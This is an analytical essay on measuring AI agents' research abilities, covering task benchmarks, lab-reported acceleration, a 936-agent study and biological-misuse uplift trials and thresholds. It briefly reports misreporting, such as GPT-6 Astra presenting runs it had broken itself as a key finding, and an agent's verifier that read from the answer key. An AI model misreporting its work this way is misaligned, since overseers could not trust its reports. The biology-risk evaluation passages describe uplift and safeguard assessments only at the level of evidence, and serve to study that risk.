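Epoch's tasks included designing graphics, writing short research reports, building interactive data tools and planning experiments. Each model received its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

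In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, 65%. That score includes partial credit, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back all the work if a person had submitted it. Hong and colleagues warn that 65% doesn't mean agents are two thirds of the way to doing the job, because the agents may have met the easier conditions. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

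One especially serious mistake could have misled a manager who read only the report. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models can do.

Epoch's choice of tasks partly explains why no model passed any of them. It removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Agents will keep failing a test that drops each task once they can do it. The removal is still good evidence of progress, because Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work, which suffers if the charts are bad.

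In November, Hong (2026) tested six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Again, none met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so they would probably be poor at judging when a draft is good enough.

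If Epoch graded both rounds the same way, the best average rose by 17 points in less than a month, while the number of tasks Epoch could hand over stayed at zero. Counting only fully completed tasks can therefore hide a lot of progress. Requiring every condition to be met may also be stricter than the standard people face in practice, since employees presumably miss some conditions in a first draft too. Epoch's staff are also grading possible replacements for themselves, which could make them strict.

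### How OpenAI arrived at 46%

OpenAI can observe far more work than Epoch because its researchers use coding agents throughout the day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how much these agents speed up its research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the report estimates how often agents finish a task without human intervention:

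| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers chose which tasks to give to an agent. Nobody picked the tasks for being easy to grade, which is an advantage over a benchmark, but they aren't a random sample of research, because researchers presumably keep for themselves many of the tasks they expect an agent to get wrong.

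In a September report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. This matters if many outcomes are unclear. Suppose the classifier can settle two thirds of the tasks and finds that the agent succeeded on half of those. The success rate over all the tasks could then be anywhere from 33% to 67%. The excluded tasks may well be the ones that need more judgment, since fixing a bug usually has a clearer outcome than interpreting an experiment. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, which may have changed some of this.

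The two reports also treat human help differently. In the September data, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November figures leave out successes that involved intervention, so they measure autonomy better but understate how useful the agents are to a researcher who doesn't mind correcting them occasionally.

OpenAI cautions that the rise since March may partly reflect changes in what its researchers delegate, not only better agents. This could matter a lot because success depends heavily on the type of task. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs trained models. If these were the only two kinds of task and monitoring grew from 20% to 50% of the total, overall success would rise from 36% to 52% without any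 improvement in the agents. But the September report found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks than before, which would hide some of the agents' improvement.

In September, OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This claim is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of less than a day, because the 35% counts only unaided work and OpenAI's announcement didn't include a success rate.

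According to the November report, the median researcher's daily use of agents in October would have cost $2,400 at the prices OpenAI charges customers. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months of access to the best agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). These figures suggest that the agents are useful, but heavy use doesn't show that their output is good, and the survey respondents work for a company that sells agents and were answering a hypothetical question.

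In interviews, however, the researchers criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of the text that agents produced in September, but that share is a poor measure of the agents' influence because a decision that redirects months of work may take one sentence.

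### 936 agents with their own journal

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the widest test of agents working with little supervision, which ran for twelve weeks in 2026. Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, led the study. People in 35 laboratories supplied hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. The 936 agents, about two thirds of them based on Claude, produced 936 studies. Most were experiments on small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code.

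Some of the agents' habits were better than those of many human scientists. Before their papers came out, 20 of the first laboratory's 62 agents publicly corrected something they had claimed. Agents reported that their main hypothesis was right in only 22.6% of all the studies, which suggests that they did not suppress disappointing results. Agents also audited headline findings by recalculating them from the saved data, and reproduced every one.

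In the last week, one laboratory founded a journal with agents as editor and referees. It handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. The referees read only the text of a paper and barely distinguished faulty drafts from corrected ones, so their reviews had little value. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts (69%), but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions (63%) because those versions disclosed the limitation.

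Agents that looked at the code did much better. When the referees stopped working because the credit had run out, the editor read the code behind three waiting papers and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. In one, the program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. The editor's warning led another agent to check its own paper and find that answers had leaked from the benchmark. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer statistically significant, so the agent withdrew the paper.

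A guest editor later turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the papers' data. These tests overturned a paper's main conclusion for 77 of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major and 24 of the 120 they had called minor. Referees evidently had some sense of what might be wrong, but testing was needed to show which of their major criticisms were justified.

Checking a number is also easier than interpreting it. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that there was no effect. This is an elementary error, because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. Some agents made the same kind of mistake that GPT-6 Astra made at Epoch. In one case, agents plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself.

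### Were the agents' ideas worse?

Ahmad and colleagues compared the agents' ideas with human ones in two ways, and the size of the gap depends greatly on the method. In the first comparison, two Gemini models rated 202 agent papers and 202 similar preprints by people, without seeing who wrote them. The human papers scored 0.39 points higher for novelty on a ten-point scale, while the agent papers scored about two points higher for rigor. The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replication. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did about as well as the human ones.

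The second comparison covered continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. It set 125 agent studies against 166 papers that major conferences had accepted:

| | Human papers | Agent studies |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced something new, such as a method, benchmark or phenomenon | 90% | 20% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method | 76% | 11% |

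Most of the agent studies diagnosed a problem in a test that the agent had built itself, and did not propose a solution.

This comparison exaggerates the gap. Conferences prefer papers that offer something new, so the human papers had been selected for novelty and the agent studies had not. The agents' community also gave negative results the same credit as positive ones, so a careful diagnosis was as rewarding as a new method. The comparison with preprints avoids the conference filter but relies on model judges that read only the text, and all 21 such judges the study tested failed a simple check with scrambled words. The agents probably did have fewer new ideas than human researchers, but neither comparison gives a good estimate of how many fewer.

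Sharing results may have made this worse. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early leading approach instead of exploring others. Many of the 936 agents also ran on the same family of models and had the same blind spots, so their opinions were not fully independent.

### Alignment research with and without a score

Alignment research aims to make AI models behave as their developers intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents work on ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents proposed training methods and data to reduce a failure without making the model less capable in general. Their best methods also worked in longer conversations, on models up to 4.7 times as large,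 and on a benchmark the researchers had set aside.

Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and the best agent methods beat theirs. The comparison was uneven because the researchers submitted one-shot methods, while the agents could optimize theirs against the benchmarks. It shows that a search by agents can beat an expert's first idea, which is useful if agents are cheap enough to run, but not that the agents had better first ideas. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas did not improve their results, so expert guidance seems to add little when progress is this easy to measure.

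*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a different skill, choosing which research to do, by asking models to pick the better of two safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. A model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% on a test of this size, so even the best result is only weak evidence of any skill. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one below it. The 77% for people shows that the experts' choices are partly a matter of opinion, but the models did not come close to that score.

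The difference matters because much of alignment research has no score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone could produce a convincing case that a new model is safe, with critical errors that neither people nor other agents notice. The paper reports no experiment, but the 936-agent study supports part of its argument, since agents there shared blind spots and were poor at judging text that they could not test by running code.

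### More results than people can check

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of ordinary coding agents a topic but no scientific ideas, and told them to make correct, useful progress and not to stop. Within weeks, the agents had written research notes, long drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science, and had proposed laboratory experiments in a sixth.

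The two researchers estimate that reviewing all of this material would take them months. They have released it unedited, which avoids the selection that makes most demonstrations hard to interpret, but nobody will know how much of it is right until somebody checks it. Their suggestion that agents can already do much of the routine theoretical research in these areas is therefore plausible but premature. The agents that Lee and colleagues tested also produced papers that looked complete, but most of those papers contained claims that the agents' own records contradicted.

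Even a company with many experts can miss errors before publication. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model on October 6, 2026, and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. OpenAI revised another 14 that day. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight smaller-scale projects in which OpenAI and academic partners used agents to update aging scientific programs. The scientists found that much of their effort moved from writing code to verifying the results.

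A large sample of known size is easier to interpret if checking takes little effort. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (September 2026) ran a single workflow over 4,452 economics replication packages, which contain the data and code that accompany published papers. The study is a demonstration, because the researchers chose the system and the problem, but the total number of packages is known, so a few good examples can't stand in for the whole collection.

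### Faster research without a control group

AI companies care more about whether research as a whole goes faster than about whether an agent finishes individual tasks. The Rundown AI reports that Anthropic estimates Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It is also a share of all work, while OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on delegated tasks, so the two figures can't be compared.

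METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks trying to measure AI's overall effect on the pace of research at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

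Both estimates are uncertain, the second more than the first. Depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, the rate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. But it thinks factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025, so Anthropic's progress can evidently speed up for other reasons. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers have to trust METR's judgment on the question that most depends on it.

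A control group would help separate these causes. The randomized laboratory trial with beginners, for example, let researchers compare people who had AI models with people who did not. An AI company could do something similar by randomly choosing which tasks its researchers may give to agents, then comparing the speed and quality of the work. If researchers at OpenAI really would rather lose 40% of their colleagues than their agents, however, such a company might have trouble finding volunteers.

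## What the evidence says about biological misuse

Demonstrations and benchmarks both influence the debate about whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon, which requires skills that few people have. Demonstrations like Robin's, in which software made most of the scientific choices, suggest that AI could replace some of those skills. Low benchmark scores look reassuring, because a person who relied on a weak agent would probably fail. But neither demonstrations nor benchmarks directly show uplift, which is how much more a person can do with AI than without it. Measuring uplift requires a controlled trial.

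### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial run in a real laboratory from June to August 2025. At publication it was the largest and longest of its kind. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions and try each task as often as they liked, but nobody gave them technical guidance. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

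The five tasks together stand in for the work of making a virus. The main question was how many people would complete the three core tasks:

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| The same, counting only regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

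The P value is the probability of seeing at least this much benefit if AI made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant if its P value is below 0.05.

So few people finished the core tasks that the main result is very uncertain. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and a survey of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates that occurred, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Concluding that the models gave no help would be a mistake, of a kind that agents in the 936-agent study often made.

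The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. It also had a larger share of participants reach the step in question for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. The clearest difference was in cell culture, the routine skill of keeping cells alive and growing, which the AI group mastered about six days sooner.

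The significant result among regular attenders is weaker than it looks. Leaving out dropouts can undo the balance that a random draw creates. The researchers also used a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit. A two-sided test would give a borderline P value of about 0.05.

After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate, probably the most useful figure from the trial, suggests that mid-2025 models gave beginners some help, though possibly none, and makes a tenfold increase very unlikely.

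### Written tests that models win

Written tests gave a very different impression. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of practical questions about laboratory methods and excludes explicitly hazardous material. Experts average 22.1% on it, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety document released with the model. The model scored 58%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar figure for experts, 21.1%, on the questions that don't require an image. It also notes that the test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

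Hong and colleagues chose the models for their trial partly because those models did well on this test and similar ones, so a poor choice of models is unlikely to explain the lack of a clear benefit.

One likely reason for the gap is that experts write the test questions. They have already noticed a problem, described it in the right terms and left out irrelevant details. A beginner has to do all this without help, and then decide whether to believe the answer. The models in the trial often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the other group, but was about equally likely to request the right ones.

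Some laboratory skills may also be easier to learn by watching someone. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Participants may have used the models badly, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. But those who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so heavier use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

*AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes such trials as much more informative about real risk than ordinary benchmarks. It summarizes this trial and two other studies. One of the others found higher completion rates in the laboratory with AI but was too small to be conclusive, and the other found a substantial benefit for biology tasks done on a computer. The three studies are consistent if AI helps most with work that requires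 no manual skill.

Later models might do better in a similar trial. Participants got access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before the end, and to Claude Opus 4.1 only four days before. Newer models would probably reduce the problem of wrong sequences, which was one of the main obstacles, since models have now passed the human score on LAB-Bench's cloning questions. Better written answers would help less with manual skills. Beginners are also likely to become better at using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

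Trained scientists may be a greater concern than beginners. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Scientists are better at recognizing bad advice, so they may gain more from the same model than the participants in the trial did.

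### Anthropic's two thresholds

Developers have to decide how to release a model before such questions are settled. Anthropic bases part of this decision on two thresholds. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people who have basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

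In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, while acknowledging that it could not be fully confident either way. It decided that the model did not have CB-2 capabilities. Its evidence was mixed:

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Two long automated virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 58%, compared with 22.1% for experts |
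| Biology experts' ratings of the model's help, from 0 to 4 | A median of 2, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time |
| Planning exercise with five teams | Graders could not reliably tell specialists' plans from generalists' |
| Reviewers' comments on open-ended work | Few new ideas, poor judgment and errors that are hard to notice |

Anthropic used the automated virology results only for the CB-1 decision. It plans to retire another automated test because it doubts that high scores mean the designs would work.

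The planning exercise is the most worrying evidence on CB-2. Five teams of biologists with doctorates and AI specialists spent 16 hours planning a defense against an imagined crop disease. The two teams that included plant disease experts scored slightly higher overall than the three that didn't, but the best of those three outscored one of the expert teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model.

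However, no team worked without the model, so the exercise can't show how much the model helped. Participants' opinions are a poor substitute for a control group. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people without AI became more convinced over time that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did.

Anthropic's case that the model does not reach CB-2 therefore rests mainly on the weaknesses that reviewers described. The model's plans were too optimistic, and some of its figures turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge it usually caught such errors, while others carried them forward. If only people who could have spotted the model's mistakes can safely rely on its advice, it has not replaced their expertise.

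Later that month, Anthropic reached the same two judgments about Claude Opus 5.5 in its *System Card* (2026), because the new model still had several of these weaknesses. Anthropic gave both models stricter biological safeguards than these judgments required. The company had updated its threshold for new weapons by August, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), so its earlier and later judgments may not be strictly comparable.

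In November, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card's results from a further exercise, in which graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic offers the same underlying model to the public as Claude Fable 5.2, with strong biology safeguards, and lets biomedical organizations apply for the less restricted version (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

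Mowshowitz agreed with the CB-2 decision but expects that somebody will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". Mowshowitz also wants to know what result would have led Anthropic to the opposite decision. Experts whom NTI consulted similarly complain that evaluation results can't guide policy until somebody defines how much risk is acceptable.

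This doubt seems justified, because the weaknesses could shrink without a new model. In Gamow Labs' tests, for example, one-sentence hints corrected GPT-6 Astra's choices. Someone seeking to misuse the model could not easily write such hints without already knowing the answer, but a better scaffold or a more skilled user might achieve a similar improvement months after a model's release. Anthropic's practice of adding strict safeguards before a model crosses CB-2 makes a late judgment less dangerous, if the safeguards work.

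### One success or the average

A common objection to reassuring average results is that a misuser needs to succeed only once, so even a low success rate may be enough if an agent or a person can try many times.

This argument is strongest when attempts are quick and results are easy to check. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, 45 attempts give about a 90% chance of at least one success. A mathematics agent can make all 45 attempts at once and use a proof checker to identify any that worked. But a person who can run only one six-week physical experiment at a time would need more than five years to make 45 attempts.

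Laboratory attempts are rarely independent. Somebody who misunderstands a method is likely to fail again for the same reason, and a failed experiment often doesn't show what went wrong. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial could repeat each task as often as time allowed, but only nine of the 153 completed the core tasks. That low success rate already includes the benefit of repeated attempts.

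A misuser would also need the whole project to work, and *PAPERBENCHX* showed that agents are much worse at whole projects than at separate steps. Full completion therefore matters more here than partial credit, and the single-success argument does not make high partial scores proof of danger.

The argument works better for many people than for many attempts by one person. If 6% of beginners can complete a task and 50 of them try independently, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will succeed, so a low average success rate doesn't rule out a rare success. A real project would be much harder than the trial, which supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and never required participants to combine them.

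An average can also hide a few people who benefit far more than the rest. Hong and colleagues looked for such a group by comparing how much AI helped participants with different reasoning skills and different experience with biology and AI. They found no clear differences, but only cell culture had enough successes to check this.

Some successes would happen without AI, so how much AI adds also matters. A 1.4-fold increase in a very rare event still leaves it very rare. But even a small increase in the chance of a catastrophe can justify precautions, which is a good reason to treat a model as having crossed CB-1 when the evidence is uncertain.

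### Whether robots change the calculation

Automated laboratories could make physical attempts much faster and easier. In the Ginkgo project, robots tested tens of thousands of GPT-5's mixtures in six months. With enough robots, the 45 experiments in the example could run side by side, and nobody would need the manual skills that the beginners lacked.

For now, this applies only to narrow kinds of work. NTI reports that commercial laboratories of this type can automate specific workflows but can't handle the range of tasks a human researcher performs. Even the Ginkgo project relied on staff to program the robots. Running more experiments also doesn't make each result easier to interpret, and many biological questions have no measure of success as simple as a protein's brightness.

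People who run these laboratories could also refuse suspicious work, if they know what to look for and who their customers are. Companies that make DNA to order need to know the same things. A bill introduced in the US Senate in February 2026 would require these companies to screen orders and verify customers. NTI described such checks as voluntary that spring.

NTI does not expect the technical limits to last. It thinks AI systems may, within two to five years, design molecules, test them and learn from the results in continuous automated cycles, which could remove the need for hands-on expertise. If so, Hong and colleagues' trial would be a poor guide to the risk, because it measured how well people do laboratory work by hand. Tests in which agents direct real equipment, such as the AI Scientists' Last Exam, would be more relevant.

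## Why a real success and a low score can both be true

The difference between one success and an average success rate matters for misuse, and it also explains much of the apparent conflict between demonstrations and benchmarks. Simple arithmetic shows how large this effect and several related ones can be. Each calculation makes a simplifying assumption, and researchers have measured how far real agents depart from several of these assumptions.

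### Retries and checkers

GPT-6 Astra fully completed a task in 14% of its attempts in *PAPERBENCHX*. At that rate, an agent that makes ten attempts has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.86^10). This assumes that every task is equally hard and that attempts are independent.

Real tasks differ in difficulty, which makes retries less useful. In the most extreme case, the agent always solves 14% of the tasks and never solves the others, so ten attempts at each task still solve only 14%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that when attempts share conditions such as task difficulty, the simple formula, which treats attempts as independent, gives an upper limit on the chance that at least one succeeds.

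Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how far below this limit agents fall. They ran several agents ten times on each of 500 software repairs. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on a single attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts, whereas the formula predicts 88%. It solved 15.5% of the tasks on all five attempts, whereas the formula predicts 0.5%. METR's tests on software tasks show the same pattern. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. They would have expected about 60% if runs were independent and success depended only on the model and the length of the task.

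Successes on research tasks are concentrated in a minority of tasks too. The ten agents in *PAPERBENCHX* had 80 full successes in 930 attempts. If these had been spread across tasks at random, about 55 of the 93 tasks would have had at least one, but only 22 did. Ten attempts at a task by the same agent would probably have even more similar results than one attempt each by ten agents.

Retries also help only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that making more attempts at math word problems made at least one correct answer more likely. But when the researchers chose the final answer by majority vote or with a scoring model, accuracy rose from 40.50% to at most 41.41%.

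Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) show in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that a checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers limits what retries can achieve. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, and the agent tries until the checker accepts something. About 77% of the accepted answers will be right if the agent solves the problem 14% of the time, but only about 17% will be right if it solves the problem 1% of the time. More attempts can't raise these percentages, because they produce wrong answers as well as right ones.

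The same checker is therefore much less useful on the hard problems that make impressive demonstrations. For example, Aletheia's checker approved all 137 of the system's wrong solutions to the Erdős problems. Very large searches are most practical in mathematics, where Lean's kernel can check formal proofs reliably and with little compute.

### The choice of problem

The hypothetical example below uses 20 problems to show how a published success can hide the average score. It assumes attempts at the same problem are independent.

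| Number of problems | Chance of success per attempt | Expected solutions with one attempt at each | Chance of solving a given problem in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | Almost 100% |
| 3 | 30% | 0.9 | 97% |
| 15 | 2% | 0.3 | 18% |

With one attempt at each of the 20 problems, the agent solves 2.8 on average, a success rate of 14%. But it has a 99% chance of solving at least one, so its developers will almost certainly have a success to publish. The published problem will probably be one of the two easiest for the agent, and readers who see only that success may expect the agent to do as well on the other 18.

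Unequal difficulty also explains much of why retries help less than hoped. With ten attempts at each problem, the agent would solve an average of about 7.7 of the 20, or 38%. If every problem had a 14% chance of success on each attempt, it would solve an average of 78%.

Selection can also make an agent look worse. If a benchmark leaves out the five problems that the agent often solves, the agent's average score falls from 14% to 2%, although its abilities haven't changed. Shi and colleagues' set of hard tasks and Epoch's set of office tasks both left out work that agents already did well.

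A selected success is still real, but it is a poor guide to how the agent will do on the next problem.

### Long chains of steps

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 50 steps without an error about 8% of the time (0.95^50). This kind of calculation assumes that accuracy is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that the agent never corrects itself, so a single error ruins the task (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*).

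If the agent can repair some of its errors, it does much better:

| Share of errors that the agent repairs | Effective accuracy per step | Chance of completing 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 8% |
| Half | 97.5% | 28% |
| Four fifths | 99% | 61% |

This assumes that a repair removes all the damage, but by the time an agent notices a mistake, it may already have overwritten files or based later decisions on the mistake. Removing all the damage is easier if the agent can go back. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore saves both the agent's working memory and the state of its computer at intervals, so the agent can return to an earlier point and try again with what it has learned. This raised success rates on long engineering tasks.

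Noticing the error is often the harder part. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside feedback. In one comparison of three older models, the weakest corrected 26.8% of its errors and the strongest only 16.7%. The strongest model made far fewer errors, and the ones it made may have been harder to spot. Outside feedback, such as a failed test or a falling score, helps an agent find such errors.

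Errors can also cause more errors. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total of numbers and planted mistakes in the record of earlier steps. Models that answered without reasoning became less accurate as the planted mistakes increased. Models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single reply. Losing track of a simple procedure is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for current agents, although a step in a research project usually takes more judgment than adding a number.

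The simple chain also doesn't fit real tasks perfectly. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a person. Gus Hamilton later found that agents do better on very long tasks, and worse on short ones, than a constant risk implies. Ord then abandoned the proposal in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

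This pattern can appear even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. Suppose an agent has 99% accuracy per step on half of its tasks and 90% on the other half. It completes 63% of ten-step tasks. Applying the simple chain to that average gives a prediction of 10% for 50-step tasks, but the true figure is 31%, almost all of it from the easier half. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that mixtures like this can produce the same curves as a falling risk, so the curves alone can't show which explanation is right.

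Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. A small model, Qwen3-8B, did a series of calculations, each depending on the previous result. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. A second model showed a larger drop. The longer lists of numbers in the longer task's instructions seemed to be the largest single cause. If research agents behave the same way, their accuracy on separate steps will overstate how well they do those steps within a whole project.

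### Meeting every condition

In *Into the Unknown*, GPT-6 Astra met 83.6% of the requirements specific to each study, but none of its 15 papers met them all. If a paper has 20 requirements and an agent has an independent 83.6% chance of meeting each one, it has about a 3% chance (0.836^20) of meeting all 20. The chance that none of 15 papers would meet every requirement is then about 65%, so a score of zero is unsurprising.

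This assumes that meeting one condition doesn't make the agent more likely to meet another. In practice, one wrong decision often causes several failures in the same paper, which leaves fewer failures in the others. In the extreme case, 83.6% of the papers would be perfect and the rest would meet no conditions. The same partial credit can therefore go with very different rates of full completion.

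*PAPERBENCHX* shows that this clustering is substantial. Its typical task has 38 conditions, and the best agent earned 59% in partial credit. If the agent had met each of 38 equally weighted conditions independently 59% of the time, it would have passed the 90% mark on fewer than one task in 100,000. It actually passed that mark on 14% of tasks, so it must do some replications well nearly throughout and go wrong in many places on others.

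Full completion can also rise suddenly. If a task has 20 independent conditions, improving the success rate on each from 84% to 97% raises the rate of full completion from 3% to 54%.

A score based on few tasks is also uncertain. Zero successes in 15 tasks are compatible with a true success rate of up to 18% (the upper 95% bound), because an agent with that rate would still fail all 15 about 5% of the time (0.82^15). This bound assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the work in question, but these were follow-ups that scientists proposed to their own papers.

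Adding more agents doesn't solve this problem. Lee and colleagues collected 135 papers from nine agents. Zero successes in 135 independent attempts would lower the bound to about 2%, but these attempts weren't independent, because all nine agents worked on the same 15 studies. If those studies or their requirements are unusually difficult, all nine agents will do badly.

### Human help and a fair chance

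The people behind a demonstration often do the parts of a project that the agent does worst. For example, an agent working alone might have a 20% chance of choosing a workable approach, a 70% chance of carrying it out and a 50% chance of recognizing whether the result is sound. If these chances are independent, it would complete the project 7% of the time. If experts chose the approach and checked the result without error, the success rate would be 70%, even though the agent would be no better at carrying out the work.

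Levent Alpöge's early guidance on the Riemann hypothesis and the oncologists' selection of leukemia proposals were examples of this kind of help. Benchmarks can include some of this help too. A scientist gave Lee and colleagues' agents a research direction, so a poor choice of topic can't explain their failures.

A benchmark may also understate what an agent can do. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the repairs in a minimal scaffold and 34.9% in one with more features. Someone who tested it only in the second scaffold would have underestimated it by almost half.

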